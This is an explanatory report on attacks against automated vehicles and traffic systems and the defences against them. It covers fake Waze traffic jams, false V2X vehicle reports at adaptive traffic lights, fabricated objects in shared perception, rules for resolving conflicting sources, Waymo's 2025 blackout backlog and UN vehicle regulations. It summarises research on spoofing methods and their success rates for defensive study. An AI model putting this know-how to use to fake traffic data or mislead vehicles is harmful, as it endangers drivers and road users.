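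News reports made the effect sound larger. Gravé-Lazi's *Technion students find way to hack Waze, create fake traffic jams* reported a jam that lasted for hours, and NoCamels' *Technion students carry out successful traffic jam cyber attack on Waze* (2014) claimed that thousands of drivers had to avoid their usual routes. Neither claim appears in the team's own paper, where they wrote that they chose the campus to limit the effect on other users.

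More important for defenders, Waze did not seem to distinguish people from scripts. Ben Sinai and colleagues had made their accounts behave irregularly, like human drivers, but the jam still appeared when they switched this behaviour off. Waze's vice president for operations replied that the company was looking into ways to prevent such attacks, according to Hayadan's *Female students at the Technion carried out a cyber attack on "Waze"*.

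*Ghost Riders* replaced the simulated phones with simple scripts and ran 1,000 invented vehicles from one server. On a rural Texas highway at night, these created a false jam that lasted the whole hour-long test. All 1,000 shared a single internet address, which Waze could have noticed. On 18 empty roads in the United States and Canada, one invented vehicle always created a false jam, because no real driver's data contradicted it.

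For ethical reasons, the researchers stopped their tests whenever real Waze users came near, so the results show what Waze displayed but not how real traffic would respond. The cars representing honest drivers in the voting test were also fake.

False jams on Waze did not spread to Google Maps, but false accidents and road works did, about two minutes later and without any check. A vehicle that consulted both services would have seen the same false accident on both, but the second service would have added no evidence because its report came from the first.

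Waze responded in October 2015 by reducing how often its app sent users' locations. After press coverage in April 2016, it disguised the app's messages, but the researchers decoded them within a day. It then required verification by text message before the app would show identifying details of nearby users, and the researchers bypassed that too. These changes mainly addressed another weakness the team had found, which let strangers track individual drivers, and did much less to prevent false traffic jams.

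In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 real phones through Berlin in a handcart, all running Google Maps navigation, and the app marked nearly empty streets as congested. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* at first warned that he might have faked it. Google did not dispute the result, and said that Maps could tell cars from motorcycles in several countries but could not yet account for travel by wagon.

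Weckert gave no figures for how many drivers the app rerouted. He did notice that the jam disappeared when a vehicle using Maps drove past at normal speed. One moving car outweighed 99 slow phones on that occasion, which is sensible because a road on which one car can drive freely is probably not blocked.

### A false jam changes the route, not the steering

The software that chooses a route is normally separate from the software that keeps the vehicle in its lane and avoids obstacles, so a vehicle that detours around a falsely reported jam still stops at red lights and for pedestrians. The usual harm is lost time. If 1,000 vehicles each lose a minute, as on the Technion detour, they lose about 17 hours in total.

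The effect on a robotaxi fleet could be more serious, depending on how the operator uses traffic data. Human drivers often ignore an app's advice, whereas a fleet may apply the same route planning to every vehicle. A false report of a jam on a main road could then send many robotaxis down the same side street and cause a real jam there. False reports of closures around a depot or charging station could keep vehicles from reaching it, so an attacker could cause a denial of service without interfering with any sensor.

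A false traffic jam also poses an indirect danger. Ben Sinai and colleagues warn that it can send drivers along a less suitable road. It can also lead vehicles to a doctored sign that they would not otherwise have passed. An attacker who can influence the route has less need to guess where a vehicle will go.

Rerouting also keeps away the drivers whose normal speeds would show that the jam is false. In the *Ghost Riders* tests, a false jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if nobody drove past, but Waze removed it within two to five minutes once speeds returned to normal. A fleet operator can find out whether a jam exists by sending one robotaxi along the road, since its own vehicles are real and measure their speed accurately. This requires a nearby robotaxi and routing software that sometimes sends a vehicle to check a reported jam instead of always avoiding it.

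### Evidence that a phone is really there

Services could also reject fake phones before counting their reports. Ben Sinai and colleagues recommend comparing each phone's reported position with the location of the mobile antenna that serves it. An attacker would then need many SIM cards and equipment near the target road. They are less confident in checks for robotic behaviour, because a skilled attacker can imitate human drivers.

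*Ghost Riders* proposes using evidence from other phones to detect invented ones. The service would occasionally ask two nearby phones to exchange a random code over Wi-Fi, which has a short range. In road tests, the exchange worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart. Each successful exchange links the two accounts. Over months, real drivers become linked to many others, while invented phones can link only to one another and to the few real phones the attacker carries around, so software can look for groups with few links to everyone else.

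The researchers simulated this with 10,000 honest users and 1,000 invented ones. They scored the method by how often it ranked a random invented account as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the attacker linked all the invented accounts through one real phone, the score stayed above 0.98. The attacker needed at least 500 real phones to bring the score down to chance. These results depend on simulated patterns of who meets whom, because no suitable public data existed.

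The method is weaker against small groups. Its score was 0.90 with 20 invented accounts, and the Technion jam needed only 15. It would not reliably stop Weckert either, because his phones were real and on the street. Proximity is evidence that a phone's reported location is true, but it doesn't show that the phone is in a car or that traffic is slow. On an empty road, where one slow vehicle is enough, an attacker with a single real phone would pass the check.

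### What a signed message proves

V2X messages have stronger protection than phone reports. The sender signs each message and attaches a digital certificate. In the certificate, a trusted authority confirms that the signing key belongs to a registered participant. A valid signature shows that the message came from someone who holds that key and that nobody has altered it since.

A valid signature does not prove that a message is true. If a car's GPS receiver accepts a false satellite signal, the car will sign a false position. A dishonest owner, or someone who has broken into the car's software, can also change the data before the transmitter signs it. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) give this as the reason V2X security standards cannot stop the attacks they describe in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*.

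| Claim about the message | Does a valid signature prove it? |
|---|---|
| A registered participant's key signed it | Yes |
| Nobody changed it after signing | Yes |
| The sender's sensors were working correctly | No |
| The sender is honest | No |
| Each certificate belongs to a different vehicle | Not necessarily |

The last row follows from a privacy measure. If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a receiver could track it, so V2X systems generally give each car several certificates and rotate them. If more than one is valid at the same time, an attacker may be able to make one car pose as several, so the system has to limit how many certificates a car can use at once.

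A digital signature is most useful on messages from traffic lights, because the road authority runs the equipment that sends them. To forge one, an attacker has to break into that equipment or steal its key. A signed message from a passing car can be trusted only as much as the car itself.

Attackers can also target the certificate system. A receiver that meets an unknown certificate may have to obtain missing information from nearby vehicles before it can check the signature. Chen's *Cyber-Attacks against AI Stack in Autonomous Driving & Intelligent Transportation* (2022) reports four flaws in the protocol for this exchange that attackers could use to stop a device from requesting, supplying or recording unknown certificates. The device could then miss a genuine collision warning because it could not verify it. Chen's group confirmed the flaws on real V2X devices, and the working group responsible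 for the standard acknowledged them and planned to fix them in the next version.

### One false vehicle at an adaptive traffic light

At some junctions, cars broadcast their positions and speeds over V2X, and software uses this data to adjust the lights and reduce the total delay. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examines I-SIG, a system of this kind sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, with sites including Anthem in Arizona and Palo Alto in California.

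In simulated traffic, the I-SIG traffic-signal system reduced total delay by 27%, but false data from one vehicle raised it by 68%, according to Trend Micro's *Single Connected Car Can Trick Smart Traffic Lights Into Causing Intersection Clogging*. If the delay without I-SIG is 100, the system lowers it to 73 and the attack raises it to 73 × 1.68, or about 123, which is about 23% more than without the system. Boing Boing's *US smart traffic flow systems vulnerability* (2018) reported that a fifth of the cars took seven minutes to cross instead of half a minute.

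The weakness was in how the software planned the lights. The researchers were looking for problems caused by design choices rather than programming mistakes, according to their project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*. Until nearly every car has a transmitter, such software has to estimate the rest of the traffic from the cars it can detect, so each report has a large influence. Chen and colleagues expected this transition to take as long as 30 years. They recommended more robust algorithms for the transition period, better roadside computers, and sensors controlled by the road authority to check the vehicles' reports.

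In *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, Shen, Wan and colleagues developed the idea of using roadside sensors by combining them with traffic invariants, regularities that genuine traffic should obey. For instance, a car that reports waiting in a queue should eventually cross the stop line, where a detector can register it. An attacker who uses a radio to report a nonexistent car cannot easily trigger that detector.

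The harm in these simulations was delay, caused by false vehicle reports that disrupted the timing of the lights at a junction. A signed message giving the colour of a badly timed light would still be correct and would match the camera image, so these false reports do not undermine V2X as a check on the camera.

### Fabricated objects in shared perception

A pedestrian hidden from an approaching car by a parked lorry may be visible to a car coming the other way. In shared perception, vehicles exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects its own sensors miss. They can share raw lidar points (early fusion), features from a neural network (intermediate fusion) or finished detections (late fusion).

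Zhang, Jin and colleagues simulated attacks by one dishonest participant, who tried either to make another vehicle detect a false car within 30 metres of it or to hide a real car within that distance. They tested each aim in 300 scenes.

| Shared data | False car appears | Real car disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86.0% | 87.3% |
| Network features | 90.0% | 99.3% |
| Finished detections | 98.7% | 0.3% |

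When vehicles share finished detections, a dishonest participant can add false objects to the combined result but can hardly ever remove a real car, because a report from one honest vehicle is enough to keep it there. Any rule that accepts an obstacle if either source reports it has this trade-off. For false cars, the scoring favoured the attacker, since it counted any overlap with the intended position as success.

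The researchers also recorded data from three instrumented cars at a test site in Michigan and replayed it with false data added. In one scene, a nonexistent car appeared in 76% of frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another, the attack hid an approaching car while the vehicle was merging, and Apollo registered a collision in the replay, though no real car crashed.

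The CAD defence has each vehicle share a simple overhead map that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. If one vehicle marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one is wrong. The receiving vehicle then merges the maps and looks for detected cars in free space and for moving objects with no matching detection.

According to the paper's summary, CAD detects 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3%. In the detailed simulation results, the detection rate is between 81% and 84% for the five successful types of attack in the table. In these tests, attackers could also falsify their own overhead maps.

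Much of this protection came from the vehicle's own sensors. CAD found 80% to 85% of false objects and 38% to 43% of missing ones, counting ordinary detection errors as well as attacks. With only the vehicle's own map, it still found 70% to 78% of the false objects and 24% to 29% of the missing ones. The other vehicles contributed most where the receiving vehicle's view was poor.

CAD also depends on timing. In a test with some of the lidar data delayed by a tenth of a second, it found only 35% of false objects and 15% of missing ones unless it corrected the maps for the movement of traffic. A shared clock is therefore as important for checks between vehicles as it is for sensors within one.

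### Small shifts that pass the checks

An attacker can avoid an obvious conflict by slightly shifting the reported position of a real car instead of inventing one. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) limited each shift to half a metre per frame. The false position mostly overlaps the true one, so CAD finds little conflict over free space. CAD detected 5% to 13% of these attacks, and the other earlier defences did no better.

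Half a metre becomes dangerous because driving software uses successive positions to predict movement:

1. The shared data place a car in the next lane slightly closer than it is, over several frames.
2. The tracking software interprets the changing position as sideways motion, with an error of about 1.4 metres.
3. The prediction software extends that motion into the future, which increases the error to roughly 3 to 5 metres.
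4. The planning software expects the car to cut in, and the vehicle brakes.

In a driving simulator, the attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and cut the vehicle's speed by 52% within a second on average. Making a stopped car appear to be outside the lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 runs. The attacker knew the perception model and was the only other connected vehicle in the simulation, so no honest participant contradicted the false data. In tests on recorded scenes, honest vehicles nearby weakened the attack only slightly.

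The attacker holds a valid certificate, so authentication does not help. Zhang, Zhang and Mao propose PoseGuard, which compares what each vehicle reports about one important object at a time. Earlier methods averaged over the whole scene, which hid small changes. On simulated recordings, PoseGuard detected 58% to 84% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 5%. On recordings from real roads, it detected about half. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average, so the vehicle would have to wait for several alarms in a row before acting.

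PoseGuard works mainly because the attacker has to exaggerate the false features to outweigh the genuine ones. Without the exaggeration, it caught only 9% to 15% of attacks in single-frame tests on the simulated data, but the attacks also succeeded less often, 42% to 68% of the time instead of 75% to 94%.

The affected cars were close by and visible to the vehicle's own lidar, so the vehicle could ignore shared data about objects it can measure well itself. Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider this option but note that nobody has found a reliable way to do it without losing information about hidden objects. Vehicles share data to learn about those objects, but the receiving vehicle cannot check that data with its own sensors. An honest third vehicle that can see the area can provide data to check it against. In the 2023 simulations, which had three to five connected vehicles per scene, honest vehicles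 could see 95.6% of the area within 30 metres. On a road with only two connected vehicles, there may be no third source of data.

### How far each attack reaches

| Attack | Who is exposed | Effect shown in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Doctored stop sign | Vehicles that pass it | One of two commercial models missed the sign |
| False reports to an adaptive light | Everyone at the junction | Long delays, in simulation |
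| False data in shared perception | Connected vehicles nearby | Needless or late braking, in simulation |
| False jam in a traffic feed | Users whose routes go that way | Detours |
| False accident in a traffic feed | Users of that service and of any that copies it | A false warning on the map |

A false traffic jam in a feed affects every make of car that uses the feed, because it doesn't rely on a weakness in the vehicle. A doctored sign affects only vehicles whose software misreads it, so having different software in different cars limits its reach. An attacker can also create false jams in several cities from one computer, whereas someone has to visit each sign to doctor it.

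Attacks on traffic feeds have the widest reach but have so far had the mildest effects, though this depends on what vehicles use the data for. If a carmaker let a feed raise a car's speed limit or override its camera, a false report could cause dangerous driving wherever the feed was used. Limiting feeds to route planning keeps the damage small. Central control also makes recovery faster, because a service can delete a false traffic jam for all its users at once, whereas a doctored sign misleads cars until someone removes it.

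## What the vehicle should do when its sources disagree

Premise 5 requires the vehicle to act safely when its sources disagree, and most disagreements are not caused by an attacker. Suppose a vehicle passes 20 speed signs an hour and its map has the wrong limit for 2% of them. The map and a sign will then conflict once every 2.5 hours on average without any attack, and the vehicle cannot stop each time.

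Attacks are much rarer than map errors. If vandals have altered one sign in 100,000, and comparison with the map exposes 95% of the altered signs, only about one conflict in 2,100 comes from an attack. Cutting the map's error rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about one in 100, but the vehicle would still meet a false conflict every 50 hours. A conflict is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the vehicle's response has to be acceptable when the cause is an outdated map.

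### Missed attacks and false alarms

Some sources can disagree slightly or greatly, so the software needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the software compares two position estimates ten times a second, the estimates normally differ by random amounts with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and an attacker adds a constant shift of 70 centimetres to one of them.

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Chance that one comparison detects the shift |
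|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | 37 seconds | 69% |
| 0.8 m | 26 minutes | 31% |
| 1.0 m | 48 hours | 7% |

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rare but lets most of the attack through. Requiring three alarms in a row at the 0.6-metre threshold works much better. False alarms then occur about once every two months of continuous driving, and the software detects the shift after 0.7 seconds on average. However, an attacker who adds only 30 centimetres would typically have about six minutes before the alarm.

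The improvement also depends on errors being independent from one comparison to the next. An out-of-date map entry is wrong every time the software checks it, so repeating the comparison removes random noise but does not correct the 2% of speed limits that are wrong. The vehicle needs a rule for handling those cases.

### Five rules for settling a conflict

Three attacks are enough to show how the common rules differ:

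- **Hidden stop sign.** Stickers keep the camera software from detecting a stop sign. The map lists the sign, and lidar finds a plate at the mapped position.
- **False low limit.** Someone puts up a 40 km/h sign beside a motorway with a limit of 120. The camera reads 40, the map lists 120, and a traffic feed shows an average speed of 110.
- **False closure.** A traffic feed carries false reports that the road ahead is closed. The map shows it open, and the camera and lidar find no barrier.

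With fixed priority, the vehicle always follows the same source when sources disagree. This suits facts for which one source is usually the most reliable, as in the European rule that favours a numbered sign over the map. It fails when someone attacks the favoured source. A vehicle that always favours its camera runs the stop sign and slows to 40 on the motorway, though it ignores the false closure. A vehicle that always favours its map handles all three attacks correctly but would drive at 120 past genuine road works.

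Weighting by confidence works best when a sensor can detect that its own data are poor, for example in fog. It fails when the corrupted source reports high confidence. A cleanly printed false sign, for instance, gives the camera software no reason to lower its confidence. For speed limits, the software also has to choose one of the readings rather than average them, since averaging 40 and 120 gives 80, which no source reported.

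It can choose better if it also considers what each mistake would cost. Suppose 2% of the stop signs on the map no longer exist, and the camera software misses 1% of those that do. If the map lists a stop sign and the camera finds none, the two explanations have the odds

(0.98 × 0.01) : (0.02 × 1) = 0.0098 : 0.02

The probability that the sign is there is only 33%, so software that picks the likelier explanation will drive on. Let *p* be that probability, *C*₁ the cost of running a stop sign and *C*₂ the cost of a needless stop. The vehicle should stop if

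*pC*₁ > (1 − *p*)*C*₂

When *p* is 33%, the vehicle should stop if running the sign would be more than about twice as bad as stopping unnecessarily, as it nearly always is. The software reaches the right decision without having to detect the attack on the sign.

A majority rule handles all three attacks correctly. The plate that lidar finds is evidence that nobody has removed the stop sign, so it supports the map. On the motorway, the traffic feed also supports the map indirectly. The rule fails when two sources share an error or are both out of date. If the police lowered the limit two minutes ago because of a crash, the map still lists 120 and the feed still shows fast traffic, so the rule rejects the camera's correct reading.

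If the vehicle always follows the most cautious reading, an attacker who wants to hide a danger has to corrupt every source that could report it. The vehicle still stops at a hidden stop sign if any source reports the sign. But any single source can also slow or stop the vehicle, so each added source makes needless stops more likely. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of five sources, the chance of fooling at least one is 41%. Slowing down is also not the safer choice on a motorway with fast traffic. If the vehicle slows to 40 km/h while traffic continues at 120 km/h, other cars close in at 80 km/h, and one 200 metres behind reaches it in nine seconds.

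The fifth rule lets outside data restrict the vehicle but never permit more than the sensors on board would allow. For speed, this means

*v* = min(*v*ₒ, *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ)

where *v*ₒ is the speed the software would choose from the on-board sensors, and *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the limits that the map and other outside sources supply. The rule differs from the previous one when on-board sensors contradict one another. If someone projects a pedestrian onto the road, the cautious rule brakes because the camera reports one, while this rule leaves the conflict to the sensor fusion, which may side with lidar.

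The rule's main advantage is that a corrupted map or traffic feed cannot make the vehicle drive faster or ignore a stop sign. An attack on outside data can still cause a denial of service, as the false closure does. The rule cannot correct an overly cautious sensor reading, so the map's correct limit of 120 does not override the false 40. A position error can also make the vehicle apply the lower limit of a nearby road, even when no report is false.

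| Rule | Hidden stop sign | False low limit | False closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera prevails | Runs the sign | Slows to 40 | Drives on, correctly |
| Weighting by confidence | Stops if the software counts costs | Slows to 40 if the sign looks clear | Drives on, correctly |
| Majority | Stops, correctly | Keeps its speed, correctly | Drives on, correctly |
| More cautious reading wins | Stops, correctly | Slows to 40 | Detours or stops |
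| Outside data may only restrict | Stops, correctly | Slows to 40 | Detours or stops |

The majority rule looks best in this table partly because the map is right in all three cases. A similar disagreement can arise in each case without an attack, when the map is wrong because the authority has removed the stop sign, lowered the motorway limit or closed the road beyond the sensors' range. Lidar can distinguish a removed stop sign from an attack, because a removed sign leaves no plate. For the motorway limit and the closure, the readings may be identical to those in an attack, and a vehicle following the majority rule then drives too fast or carries on until its sensors detect the barrier.

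A maker can use different rules for different facts. Stopping at a mapped stop sign delays the vehicle by a few seconds, so the cautious reading is sensible there. A reported closure can change the route while the on-board sensors continue to control steering and braking. If the vehicle sees an isolated 40 sign on a motorway, it should look for more evidence, such as a second sign or other drivers slowing down. Meanwhile, it can slow gradually instead of adopting either limit at once. This doesn't protect against an attacker who puts up a convincing series of signs, but it greatly reduces the effect of a single sign.

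### Slowing down, stopping and asking a person

When the rules do not settle a conflict, the vehicle can slow down to gain time. At 30 km/h instead of 50, it needs less than half the distance to stop. It also gets more chances to read each sign, which makes hiding attacks harder but appearing attacks easier. For example, if an appearing attack has a 10% chance of working on each reading, and halving the speed increases the number of separate readings from four to eight, the probability that it works at least once rises from 34% to 57%.

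The next step is a minimal-risk stop, in which the vehicle abandons the trip and stops in the safest place it can reach. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vehicle-security company's summary of the UN rules on automated driving, calls the intended state a "Mitigated Risk Condition". Under those rules, a vehicle that relies on a human fallback must reach that state by itself if the person does not respond. The stop requires working sensors. A vehicle with a false position may be unable to find the hard shoulder, and one that loses a sensor needs what Zhou and colleagues call "graceful failover", a planned switch to the remaining sensors. Stopping in the lane requires less information but leaves an obstacle in traffic.

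Robotaxis can also ask a person for help. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says automated vehicles generally stop and request remote assistance when they are unsure (Fortune, 2025). A person is a very good check against some attacks, such as stickers that mislead a neural network but may leave a stop sign readable to someone looking at the camera image. However, the remote assistant sees the road through the vehicle's sensors, so an official-looking false sign can deceive both the person and the vehicle. Checking the road authority's records would add independent evidence, though it would take longer.

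### How caution can block a street

An attacker may want only to make a vehicle stop needlessly. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, the vehicle stopped at a green light because a cautious rule worked as its designers intended. If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, one robotaxi that blocks it for 15 minutes can delay about 150 of them. Fooling many robotaxis at once also overwhelms the people who are supposed to help them.

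On 20 December 2025, a power failure that cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco caused such an overload without an attacker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but may ask a person to confirm this. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo paused its service and sent the vehicles back to its depots in waves.

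Waymo gives no figures for requests, staff or waiting times, but a simple model shows how quickly a backlog can form. Let *λ* be the number of requests per minute, *c* the number of assistants and *s* the minutes each request takes. If requests come in faster than the staff can answer them, the backlog after *T* minutes is

*B* = (*λ* − *c*/*s*)*T*

Suppose a fleet of 4,000 vehicles asks for help at every false speed-limit conflict. At 0.4 conflicts per vehicle per hour, that is about 27 requests a minute. Twenty assistants who need 30 seconds per request can answer 40 a minute, so they keep up. If the rate then jumps to 100 a minute for ten minutes, a backlog of 600 requests builds up, and the last vehicle in the queue waits 15 minutes. After the rate returns to 27, the assistants need another 45 minutes to clear the backlog, so a ten-minute disturbance causes delays for almost an hour.

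Average demand is a poor guide to staffing because a blackout affects many vehicles at once. A blackout may also disable the fallback. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic lights, and warned that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in a natural disaster. Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog and does not mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much, if at all, the network failures contributed.

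Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis also blocked others. Freeing one could therefore require moving another first, which may be slow if remote assistance handles each vehicle separately. Grouping requests from the same junction would save time because one answer could serve every vehicle there, but a wrong answer would then affect them all.

Koopman attributed the event to an "operational management failure", as Fortune quotes him, and not to the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that after a mishandled blackout, regulators should require proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. The same reasoning applies to deliberate disruption, since a test with one vehicle and one assistant would never have produced the queue.

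Waymo responded by giving its vehicles information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This goes against the fifth rule, because outside data allow the vehicle to do more. Vehicles that know about an outage need less help, but a false outage report could make them less careful at a junction where the lights still work and the camera cannot detect them. Continuing to treat such a junction as a four-way stop limits this risk, as would accepting outage reports only from an authenticated source. Waymo does not say where its outage data come from or how it checks them.

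### What vehicle regulations require

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes most international vehicle rules. The forum's main rule on security is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025). New vehicle models must meet it to be approved in the countries that apply it. It requires the maker to run a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess each model, and keep monitoring it for attacks after sale.

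The risk assessment must cover a list of threats that includes false V2X and satellite messages, Sybil attacks and interference with sensors. An authority must refuse approval if the maker omits any threat on the list. A 2023 supplement improved the explanations and examples of spoofing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a page on a site that tracks vehicle rules. The maker must also consider how the vehicle's parts interact with each other and with external systems, which should bring sensor fusion, maps and traffic feeds into the assessment.

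The testing provisions are less specific. The maker must test its security measures before approval, and the authority tests a sample of them on a vehicle, focusing on high risks. The authority can therefore ask for a demonstration if a maker lists sensor fusion as its protection against false satellite signals. But the provisions do not prescribe an attack on a fused system, and they set no maximum rate of missed attacks or needless stops. The regulation's examples of denial of service involve flooding a network with data or blocking messages, not provoking a cautious vehicle to stop.

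The regulation may not cover doctored signs. It defines cyber security as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker on a sign leaves every component intact and changes only the camera's image. A maker could therefore argue that doctored signs fall outside the definition, but an authority could reply that the assessment must also cover "any other relevant risk".

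ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for cyber-security engineering in road vehicles, gives makers a process for finding and treating such risks but does not prescribe technical solutions. UN Regulation 155 mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of what approval staff should know, so following the standard does not guarantee that anyone has tested the fused system by trying to deceive it.

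UNECE's forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* expected the regulation to take effect about a month later. The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Japan's representative said they rely more on the maker's safety management, monitoring on the road and a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

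None of the cited descriptions of these rules mentions a compulsory test against deliberate deception. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) lists the draft's main provisions, including driving performance, the maker's test environment and monitoring after deployment, but not cyber security or deception. A short summary can omit a requirement, so this is only weak evidence that none exists. AUTOCRYPT describes cyber security as a responsibility throughout the vehicle's life, consistent with UN Regulation 155. That would leave testing against deception largely to Regulation 155, whose tests are unspecified.

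The general safety standard could still cover some attacks. According to AUTOCRYPT, it requires an automated vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent human driver and to avoid injuries that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. A competent driver would stop at a stop sign with a few stickers on it, and a decade of published attacks makes such attacks foreseeable. An assessor could therefore reasonably expect the safety case to address them.

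Leaving the tests open lets an assessor who judges a safety case ask for attacks designed against that vehicle's own checks, whereas makers could tune their software to pass a fixed set of doctored signs. But it also means that two assessors may demand very different evidence. UN Regulation 155 is meant to limit such differences by requiring authorities to share their methods and criteria before they grant their first approval.

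These rules have less force in the United States, where Waymo and Tesla run their largest driverless services. The country has not joined the 1958 Agreement, under which UNECE issues Regulations 155 and 185. It belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which covers the Global Technical Regulation, but according to NHTSA, each member decides through its own process whether to adopt all or part of the text. A member that cannot adopt it must give notice.

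UNECE's experts are still working on how authorities should apply the new rules. Draft guidance covers failures, mitigated risk conditions and confirmatory testing, and the experts expected to refine it for their September 2026 session, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026). They also plan at least two rounds of amendments to the rules. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for intermediate drafts and January 2029 as the deadline for final ones.
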